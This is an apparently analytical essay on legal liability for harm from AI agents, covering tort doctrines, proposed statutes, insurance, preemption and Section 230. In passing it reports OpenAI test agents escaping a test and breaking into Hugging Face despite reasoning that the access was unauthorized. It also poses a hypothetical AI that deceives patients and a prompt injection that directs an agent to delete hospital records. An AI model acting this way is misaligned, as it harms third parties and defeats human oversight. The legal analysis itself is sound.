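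### Tobacco, opioids and climate change

States have used nuisance law against whole industries before, with mixed results. In the 1990s they included nuisance among their claims against tobacco companies. Courts never fully tested the theory because 46 states settled in 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement restricted cigarette advertising, but the states spent most of the money on things other than tobacco control.

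The opioid cases produced settlements of more than $50 billion, with most of the money reserved for dealing with addiction. But governments also lost a major case in 2021, when Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. The court held that nuisance law did not cover the making, marketing and selling of a lawful product, in part because the company could not control the drugs after selling them.

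Climate cases have had less success. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced the states' federal common-law nuisance claims. Some state-law claims have survived longer, such as Honolulu's case against oil companies, which Hawaii's highest court allowed to proceed in 2023.

The Oklahoma decision is a greater threat to Florida's nuisance claim than to California's. Florida, like Oklahoma, is complaining about a product that people use at home. California is complaining about something OpenAI did on its own computers with agents it could have switched off, which is closer to the polluting factory. But factory pollution is usually visible and continuous, while escapes from AI tests are occasional and hard to predict, so a judge might decide that negligence law suits them better.

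### Published safety promises

A company's safety promises can make existing law easier to enforce because the state can compare what the company said with what it did. In a deception case, the court can start with the monitoring the company described, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it first has to decide what monitoring of an AI agent would have been reasonable.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that consumer-protection law could apply to Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes, even though the statements were not about the shoes themselves. By the same reasoning, the law could apply to OpenAI's statements about how it tests models, even if they don't describe the models it sells. Vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" are much harder to challenge because they are hard to prove false.

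If older law only punishes broken promises, careful lawyers may advise companies to promise less. A statute like SB 53 reduces that problem by requiring large developers to publish commitments. Fortune (2026) reports an early dispute in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company had rated a high cybersecurity risk. A new statute can strengthen older law by creating statements that a state can hold a company to, though companies can still write commitments that are easy to meet.

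California also has commitments that OpenAI made directly to the state. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that when OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. A state can enforce such an agreement without showing that consumers relied on it, but few developers need a state's permission to restructure.

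A state cannot use deception law against a developer that tells the truth about its poor safeguards. If OpenAI had warned the public that its test agents might escape and attack other companies, Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in, but the state would have had no misleading statement to sue over. It would have had to prove that the testing itself was unfair, unlawful or a public nuisance, and those theories have the least precedent.

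## Gaps that no branch of existing law closes, and proposals for strict liability

Each branch of existing law has its own weak point. Hacking law usually requires intent, for example, and negligence law does not compensate victims for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented. Other problems affect victims whichever law they rely on. Several scholars and campaigners propose strict liability, which would solve some of these problems much better than others.

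### Evidence inside the company

To prove carelessness or a defect, a victim usually needs to know how the developer trained, tested and monitored the agent, but the developer holds most of that information. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, calls this an "impossible burden" in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026).

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, for example when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light. But a losing trade or a wrong drug dose may look like an honest mistake, and then the victim needs records to prove fault. The European Union's disclosure rules would help only some victims get them.

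Once a lawsuit is under way, American plaintiffs can demand only documents that exist. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI labs disclose so little about their testing and safety measures that it is hard to verify their safety claims or establish liability. It proposes standard safety documentation, modelled partly on practice in nuclear energy and aviation software.

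Negligence law may discourage developers from studying their own models. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay about the Hugging Face attack, pointed out that if a company finds evidence of a risk, that evidence can later help prove it was careless to ignore the risk. Strict liability removes this reason for staying ignorant, because the developer is liable regardless of what it knew. The victim would still have to prove which agent did the damage, and Hugging Face at first did not know whose model had attacked it.

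### One harm, several companies

Arnold (2023) warned in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, that victims may first sue the company closest to the harm, even if it is a small business that could have done little to prevent it. Large developers can also use contracts to pass their liability to such businesses.

Arnold recommended joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any responsible company. That company can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose an agent causes $10 million in damage, and a court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the company that built the agent and 50% to a deployer that has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the victim collects $5 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim collects all $10 million, and the two solvent companies cover the bankrupt one's share.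 Many US states have restricted the rule, partly because a company with a small share of the blame can end up paying for everything.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. If someone uses such a model to attack a water supply, the attacker is liable but may be "judgment-proof", the legal term for a defendant with no money to pay damages. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a terrorist group, which has few assets that a court can reach and is unlikely to fear a lawsuit.

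The developer may have plenty of money, but it can blame the attacker's crime or changes to the model. Arnold suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable for the malicious use of published or stolen weights. Liability for stolen weights alone would be a mistake, because companies could avoid it by publishing their weights. Arnold also accepted that open publication is a major source of innovation, and suggested limiting the liability to the largest developers or offering a safe harbour.

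### Unreported incidents and late rulings

Tort law imposes no general duty to report incidents, and statutes fill only part of that gap. Most American breach-notification laws concern personal data, and California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report only certain serious incidents. Near misses are even easier to keep quiet. If an agent tries to break into a hospital's computers and fails, the hospital probably has no loss to sue over, although other developers could learn from the attempt.

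Strict liability would not fill this gap and might widen it, because companies would have a reason not to report incidents if reporting showed victims whom to sue. A reporting law would work better. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to report safety incidents to federal and state regulators.

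Courts also act late. The Character.AI case settled almost two years after Sewell Setzer's death, with no ruling on liability. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Gabriel Weil's summary of a longer law review article, notes that courts can't credibly announce their policies in advance because they can only decide cases as they come. If AI improves quickly, developers may make their riskiest decisions before the first important judgment, whereas a legislature can set the rule in advance.

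### Harm larger than the company

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. If the developer is worth $20 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected payout is $20 million. The other $480 million of expected harm falls on the victims or on taxpayers.

The developer therefore has little financial reason to take precautions that would be well worth their cost to everyone else. The table shows two.

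| Precaution | Cost | Fall in expected harm | Fall in expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the probability of the catastrophe | $100 million | $250 million | $10 million |
| Halve the size of the catastrophe | $5 million | $250 million | $0 |

Reducing a catastrophe's harm from $500 billion to $250 billion would save the developer nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Weil makes the same point in Noema, arguing that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to prevent worse harm.

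Strict liability does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the $5 million precaution is the only one available. Under negligence law, a developer that takes it has been reasonably careful and avoids the expected payout of $20 million. Under strict liability, the developer faces the same expected payout whether or not it takes the precaution, so it has no financial reason to take it.

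The largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so the problem starts at a higher level of harm for them. But much of their value is expected future profit, which might vanish after a catastrophe and leave victims much less to collect.

### Weil's punitive damages

Weil offers the most developed answer to this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes making companies strictly liable for a class of harms from advanced AI and requiring them to carry insurance. He would also add punitive damages, paid on top of compensation, when a system does limited harm that is connected to a much larger risk. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, because afterward it might have no money left or there might be no courts to sue in.

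Weil's example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they fall ill. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable one might do so with far worse results. Each patient would receive punitive damages of

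S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

where

- N is the expected harm that victims could never collect compensation for
- CP is this patient's compensation, and CT is the total for all the harm that can be compensated
- EP measures how far preventing this patient's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries

Suppose the system carried the catastrophic risk described above, so that N is $480 million. The patients' losses total $40 million, and one patient lost $1 million. If that patient's injury is as closely connected to the catastrophic risk as the average patient's injury, the patient receives one-fortieth of $480 million, or $12 million. If the connection is half as strong, the patient receives $6 million.

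The "E" terms are there to stop companies from gaming the formula by training their models to avoid small, embarrassing failures while leaving the dangerous tendency in place. Weil wants injuries to count for more when preventing them would also make a catastrophe less likely.

Estimating N is the hardest part. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. Juries would judge the risk as it appeared when the company trained or released the system. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred, and the award would change by the same factor.

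Another problem is that Weil defines CT as the expected total but suggests that a court could simply count the harm the system actually did. If there was only a 50% chance that the system would injure anyone before a catastrophe, the developer might never have paid the $480 million, so its expected payment was only $240 million. A jury could correct for this by doubling the award, but it would need to estimate another probability.

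Weil admits that the law would have to change a great deal. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route. Even punitive awards authorized by statute might be unconstitutional, because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The patient's punitive award is twelve times the compensation.

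### The CLAIM Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy, by contrast, would let a developer escape liability if it showed that its safeguards were reasonable. Contract law helps third parties least. Trahan's draft would make it easier for them to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

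The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It would apply only if an AI model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage could be met cumulatively over 12 months. The attack on Hugging Face would fall far below all of these thresholds.

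Only developers that had trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations would be liable, and only for models capable of causing such a catastrophe. Because the threshold applies to the developer, a company that had crossed it once could also be liable for its smaller models. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing, and never crossed the threshold, would not be liable.

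The bill addresses several of the cross-cutting problems. Victims would not have to prove fault or a defect. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, and a developer that published the model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Contracts could not shift this liability to deployers or users. A savings clause would preserve all other claims, so the bill would exempt nobody from existing law.

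But the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside. It applies to the harms most likely to exceed a developer's assets, so victims might win in court and still collect only a fraction of their losses. The cut-off is also sharp. If a model killed 99 people, their families would have to rely on ordinary law, while a hundredth death would let all the families sue without proving fault.

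The Future of Life Institute has published a companion bill on product liability that treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer. Under the bill, victims could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

### Advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity

Courts already impose strict liability for blasting, and Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, proposes extending it to advanced AI. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI, like blasting, creates a risk that safeguards cannot completely remove, in this case to computer systems. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide what careful AI development looks like.

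Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable for the harm. The ARCH Act would exempt both, unless the host was also a frontier developer. Joint liability would help victims of open models, because the host would often have money even if the user did not. But, like vicarious liability, it could be harsh on consumers whose agents cause harm they didn't ask for.

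### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that where liability depends on someone's state of mind, a company might escape it by using software that has none. They would have the law presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design, run or use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care.

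Ayres and Balkin give the example of a model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. A politician suing a newspaper over such a claim must prove that the newspaper knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A model cannot know or disregard anything in this sense. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether the designer took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering the output and testing the system. They argue that the more demanding standard exists to protect human freedom of speech, and that a program has no such freedom.

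Their proposal would apply strict liability only where the law would already impose it on a human doing the same thing, so many careful developers would still owe nothing. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's liability would depend on whether it had designed and run its test carefully, rather than on whether anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. That rule is sensible for damages claims, but in criminal law it would set the same low threshold as the negligence standard in Hawley and Murphy's bill.

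*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) instead proposes that courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. It draws on experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies. OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, which would be an obvious piece of evidence under this approach.

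*We should push for no-fault liability* goes further, proposing that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, even criminally, as if they had done it themselves. One critic replied that a dog's owner should pay for a bite victim's stitches, but that it would be "deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another noted that people could avoid the rule by creating a shell company to run the AI.

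The main proposals differ most over who pays.

| Proposal | Who pays | Harms covered | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | Companies that train or deploy advanced AI | A class of AI harms, plus the related risk of catastrophe | Reasonable care is no defence |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm done by their agents | Reasonable care is no defence |
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophes above set thresholds | Only that the developer's part was too remote or, for published weights, that the harm was unforeseeable |
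| Porcaro | The host and the user | Harm from testing or using advanced AI | Reasonable care is no defence |
| Ayres and Balkin | Designers, deployers, hosts and users, according to their roles | Harms the law already covers | Usually reasonable care |

### Whether courts could do this without a statute

People who think existing law is enough can reply that courts invented strict liability for dangerous activities and could extend it to AI. Weil agrees that courts could do this, and Porcaro expects someone to make the argument in court soon. Ryan Calo doubts that judges would accept it, at least if they consider AI socially useful, and there are three good reasons for his doubt.

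The doctrine traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, as Porcaro acknowledges, whereas hacking usually causes financial loss. It also applies only to uncommon activities, and using an agent is no longer uncommon, though training a frontier model still is. Courts also prefer negligence law when care would have prevented the accident. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for shipping a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway car, because nothing showed that the leak would have happened even with careful handling. OpenAI could make the same argument about its test, since closing the link to the proxy program might have stopped the agents from getting out.

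The ARCH Act would settle the matter by statute, declaring frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. Both the act and Trahan's draft would add liability, so they count against the claim that AI-specific legislation mainly creates exemptions. But neither is law, so they are weak evidence about the statutes that legislatures pass.

### Paying for what users do

Strict liability may also make developers pay for other people's choices. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do is still unsettled. If the developer always pays, a hospital has less reason to supervise its agents, and careful customers may pay higher prices to cover accidents caused by careless ones.

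The ARCH Act reduces this problem by leaving deployers and users liable under other laws. But it voids any contract that would make them reimburse the developer for liability under the act, even if a deployer ignored clear warnings. Voiding these contracts is easier to justify for a terrorist attack than for a hospital's mistake. A terrorist will not pay damages even if the law requires it, and the developer may be the only solvent party that could have prevented the attack. A hospital can usually pay for harm caused by its own carelessness, so a court should be able to make it contribute.

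### Insurance and exclusions

Insurance could increase the amount that victims collect and make developers more careful before anyone gets hurt. Under Weil's proposal, the required cover would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company could train or release a model only if an insurer would sell it an affordable policy. An insurer has reason to be sceptical of a developer's optimism, because it stands to lose money if that optimism is misplaced.

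However, insurers have reasons not to cover AI agents. Weil and colleagues expect most agents to run on models from a handful of developers, so one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers can cover house fires because few houses burn on the same day. Weil and colleagues also warn that the failure of an AI system controlling critical infrastructure could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than the industry can insure.

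Some insurers have begun to exclude harm done by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies covering professional mistakes and the liability of company directors. A small business may therefore deploy an agent without realising that its ordinary policy no longer covers damage the agent causes.

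Specialist insurance for AI risks exists but is narrow. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy may not pay out if an agent makes no more mistakes than its developer predicted. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 0.1% of the losses from a $500 billion catastrophe.

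Insurers wrote these exclusions when most AI companies faced only ordinary liability, so strict liability is not their only reason to withdraw. It could still speed up their withdrawal by making claims easier to win. If no insurer would cover a frontier model at any price, Weil's insurance requirement would effectively ban training it. People who consider such models too dangerous to build might welcome that, but a legislature should decide openly whether to ban them.

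### Harm that money cannot repair

Nobody could sue after human extinction, and compensation does not bring back people killed in a smaller disaster. Weil replies that the prospect of paying damages should prevent some of these disasters. But he concedes in an article for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks when smaller accidents are unlikely to come first, because without those accidents courts have no case in which to award the punitive damages. He also accepts that liability cannot deal with racing. If one company's progress pushes its rivals to hurry and take less care, the law could not reasonably make the first company pay for what the rivals do.

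Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue in Lawfare that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. They note that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, so regulation can also make lawsuits easier to win. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability should be central because it directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost.

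Weil's case is strong for harms that leave a victim able to sue and a company able to pay, but much weaker for a catastrophe that comes without warning. Arnold similarly advised Congress that the law should encourage companies to quickly detect and fix harms they can contain and remedy, but should impose duties on them before anything goes wrong when the harm would be hard to undo.

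## How a statute can take liability away

Legislatures have often reduced an industry's liability. Some statutes do this openly by barring lawsuits, while others do it through a safety rule that doesn't mention lawsuits. How much a victim loses depends on which method the legislature chose.

### One accident under eight devices

Suppose a billing company runs an AI agent on a hospital's computers, and the agent deletes the hospital's patient records. The hospital loses $10 million restoring them and sending patients elsewhere. The agent's developer had carelessly given it permission to delete files that it only needed to read. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and its contract with the billing company caps that company's liability at $500,000.

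This example assumes that under ordinary negligence law a court would treat the deletion as property damage and order the developer to pay the full $10 million. In some places, the court could do so only if the hospital was blameless. In four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

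| Device | What it does | What the hospital can recover from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Bars the claim even if the developer was careless | Nothing |
| Safe harbour | Protects a developer that meets stated conditions, such as a yearly audit | Nothing if the developer met them and the protection is complete; otherwise $10 million |
| Affirmative defence | Defeats the claim if the developer proves certain facts | Nothing if the developer proves them; otherwise $10 million |
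| Presumption of reasonable care | Treats the developer as careful unless the hospital proves otherwise | $10 million if the hospital has good enough evidence |
| Damages cap of $1 million | Limits the amount of compensation | $1 million |
| Preemption | Displaces state law with federal law | Nothing, unless federal law gives the hospital its own claim |
| Enforcement by government alone | Lets only officials sue over a breach of the statute | $10 million, if the statute leaves negligence law in force |
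| Narrow definition | Leaves this agent outside the statute | $10 million under negligence law, but no help from the statute |

Where the developer pays nothing, the hospital can still claim $500,000 from the billing company, unless the statute protects deployers too.

A safe harbour, which protects a company in return for doing something specified, is often also an affirmative defence, which the company must prove in court. If an audit certificate gives the developer an affirmative defence, the developer must show that the certificate is valid and covers this agent, and the hospital may see the developer's internal documents before a judge decides. Immunity can end the case before the hospital sees any of them.

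A presumption of reasonable care may change little, because the hospital already has to prove carelessness. It matters more if the statute requires unusually strong evidence to rebut it or limits how a victim can do so. In Texas, for example, a manufacturer that followed a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable for the design. The victim can rebut that presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld information from the regulator, whereas a presumption that nobody could rebut would have the same effect as immunity.

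Federal preemption can remove far more liability, because negligence, product liability and contract law are mostly state law. The hospital would be left with federal statutes such as the CFAA, which applies only if someone intended unauthorized access.

Government-only enforcement and narrow definitions don't remove existing liability by themselves, but they can when a legislature combines them with preemption. For example, a federal act could bar all state lawsuits over AI agents, impose safety duties only on the developers of very large models, and let only a federal agency enforce those duties. If the hospital's agent ran on a smaller model, the hospital would lose its negligence claim and the developer would owe no federal duty in its place.

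### Reducing liability without saying so

A federal statute that expressly overrides state law can bar lawsuits without mentioning them. In 1976 Congress barred states from imposing any "requirement" on medical devices that differed from or added to the federal ones. Twenty years later, a Medtronic catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the duties tort law places on manufacturers are also "requirements". Because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a detailed review, most of Riegel's claims failed. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules. A federal AI law that barred state "requirements" for AI models could therefore end many lawsuits, even if its supporters spoke only of state regulation.

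Preemption can also be implied. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord and argued that Honda should have fitted it with a driver's airbag. Federal rules for that year required airbags or other automatic restraints in only some new cars. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda. The Transportation Department had wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of restraints gradually, and the majority thought a state-law duty to install airbags would frustrate that plan.

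The car safety act even had a savings clause, under which complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court held that this clause preserved lawsuits in general, but not a lawsuit that conflicted with the purpose of a federal rule.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court left the manufacturer liable. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable for an inadequate warning because the FDA had approved the label. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three, because Congress had never enacted a preemption clause for prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

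Honda had also been free to do more, but the results differed because the Court believed that the Transportation Department had deliberately sought a variety of restraints, while it found no comparable federal policy against a stronger drug warning. The Court narrowed *Geier* further in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), holding that a rule that gives manufacturers a choice blocks lawsuits only if preserving that choice was an important aim of the rule. An AI regulator could still repeat *Geier* by accident. If it let developers choose between human approval, detailed logs and restricted permissions to compare them, the hospital might be unable to argue that only restricted permissions were good enough.

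A safety statute can also weaken a claim without replacing any existing law, because a developer's compliance with the statute is evidence of reasonable care. Courts usually treat a statutory standard as a minimum, so the hospital could argue that a careful developer would have done more. But if the statute required only a yearly risk report and the developer had filed a good one, a jury might decide that the developer had done enough.

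A savings clause can prevent most of this if it protects state tort claims from both express and implied preemption and makes clear that compliance is no defence, even when a claim would require more than the federal rule does. The clause in Geier addressed compliance but was not clear enough about implied preemption. A draft federal AI bill from March 2026 has a similar weakness. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the bill would preserve "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", but some of its provisions would override state law that "conflicts with" them. A developer could use those provisions to make Honda's argument.

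### Nuclear power and vaccines

Two American industries received protection from lawsuits along with a system for paying victims.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. Private insurers could cover only $60 million, so the government promised the other $500 million. Today the industry funds the system. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and if the damage exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, for a total of about $16 billion. In the most serious accidents, operators give up defences such as the victim's own carelessness, and victims do not have to prove fault.

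This gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. But the cap is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Above the cap, the act commits Congress only to consider further help. Victims of Three Mile Island, the worst American reactor accident, did not benefit from the no-fault rules because the regulator decided the accident was not serious enough to trigger them.

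The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 followed a wave of lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers had left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Under the act, people who believe a vaccine injured them must first claim from a federal fund. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the fund. Claimants do not have to prove fault, and if their injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, they usually do not have to prove causation either.

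Haykel reports that the fund has paid more than $4 billion. In return, patients lost one of their main claims. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the act bars every claim that a covered vaccine's design was defective. The act also limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000, an amount Congress has never raised. Besides the fund, the public received information, because manufacturers must keep detailed production records and report certain adverse reactions.

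### Websites and guns

Congress created no fund when it protected websites in 1996 and gun companies in 2005.

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts because it removed some of them. A service that removed nothing was safer, so the ruling discouraged moderation. Section 230 protects services from this liability whether or not they moderate. Congress hoped they would remove harmful material but did not require it, and someone defamed by a user can normally sue only that user, who may be anonymous or have no money.

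The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against gun manufacturers and sellers over crimes others commit with their products. It also ended suits that cities had already filed. The industry gave up little in return, although the same legislation required dealers to supply a safety device with most handguns.

The gun act's exceptions have allowed some victims to sue. Under one, a company can be liable if it knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue Remington under Connecticut's consumer-protection law, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. Mexico made a similar argument, but the Supreme Court unanimously held in 2025 that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that manufacturers aided illegal sales.

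An AI statute modelled on the gun act would protect a developer when a user ordered an agent to commit a crime. It would not affect the hospital's claim, because nobody used the billing agent criminally. A statute modelled on the vaccine act would affect that claim but give the hospital a fund to claim from instead.

### Section 230 and AI output

Section 230 protects an online service from claims that treat it as the publisher of information someone else provided. It does not protect the service from claims over information it helped to create, because the statute defines a provider of information as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

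A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the company behind it is naturally seen as at least partly responsible for them. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that a service could claim immunity only if it had not contributed to creating the content, according to Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same at a Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. A senator quoted in Marcus's *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all* said Sam Altman had also agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI.

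The opposing argument is that a chatbot only rearranges other people's words at a user's request. In 2023 Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, compared ChatGPT to the search previews that courts already protect. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this "remix" argument should fail when a false claim did not exist before the chatbot made it. The remix argument is stronger when a chatbot accurately repeats a false statement from a website, or when a user supplies most of the material. In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photos of them into sexual images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230. Even in that case, xAI would have to explain how a user could be the sole creator of an image that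 Grok generated.

The closest rulings concern fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms. On 24 March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled in two cases about them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the ads, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta had reviewed the ads and targeted them at users, and they lost (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026, *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*). In June, before the *Bouck* plaintiffs had proved what Meta's tools did, the judge dismissed their case on a ground unrelated to AI, that federal securities law preempted it (Goldman, 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*).

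But another California judge held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate other people's posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). Courts disagree about whether the protection covers algorithms that recommend posts. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit allowed a suit over TikTok's recommendations to a child, while a New York appeals court protected Meta's recommendations.

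No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own statements, partly because developers have avoided the question. A researcher who worked on the suit over Sewell Setzer's death told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in that case. Google did not include Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing a Delaware defamation suit over 22 statements its AI tools allegedly made about the activist Robby Starbuck. The judge let the suit proceed in July (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

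Developers have good reason not to invoke Section 230. It requires a company to argue that the words are someone else's, which conflicts with a free-speech defense, where the company usually claims them as its own. A company may also win without either argument. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court found for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT made mistakes.

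Germany has no equivalent of Section 230. In a preliminary order, a Munich court told Google to stop its AI search summaries from falsely linking two publishers to scams, and held Google directly responsible for the claims, according to UTS (2026).

### Section 230 and agents' actions

Section 230 should not protect the developer of the billing agent, because the hospital is complaining that the agent deleted its records, which has nothing to do with publishing anyone's words. The same is true of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Section 230 also has an exception for federal criminal law, so it could not block a prosecution under the CFAA.

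Some cases are less clear. If an agent posts a defamatory message its user wrote, the developer has a good argument that the words are the user's, but that argument is much weaker if the agent wrote the message after a vague instruction. A website that hosts agents built by other people might claim protection for hosting them, but probably not for running one itself.

A prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a criminal hides text on a web page that tells the billing agent to delete everything. The developer could argue that the harmful information came from the criminal. But the hospital would be suing because the agent followed a stranger's instructions and had permission to delete the records, not because the text was published. Courts have become more willing to separate a product's design from the content that passes through it. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts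 let the state sue over Instagram's allegedly addictive features, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. Teachout therefore goes too far in writing for The Capitol Forum that Section 230 "blocked ordinary negligence or product-liability law" for three decades, though it did block much of it.

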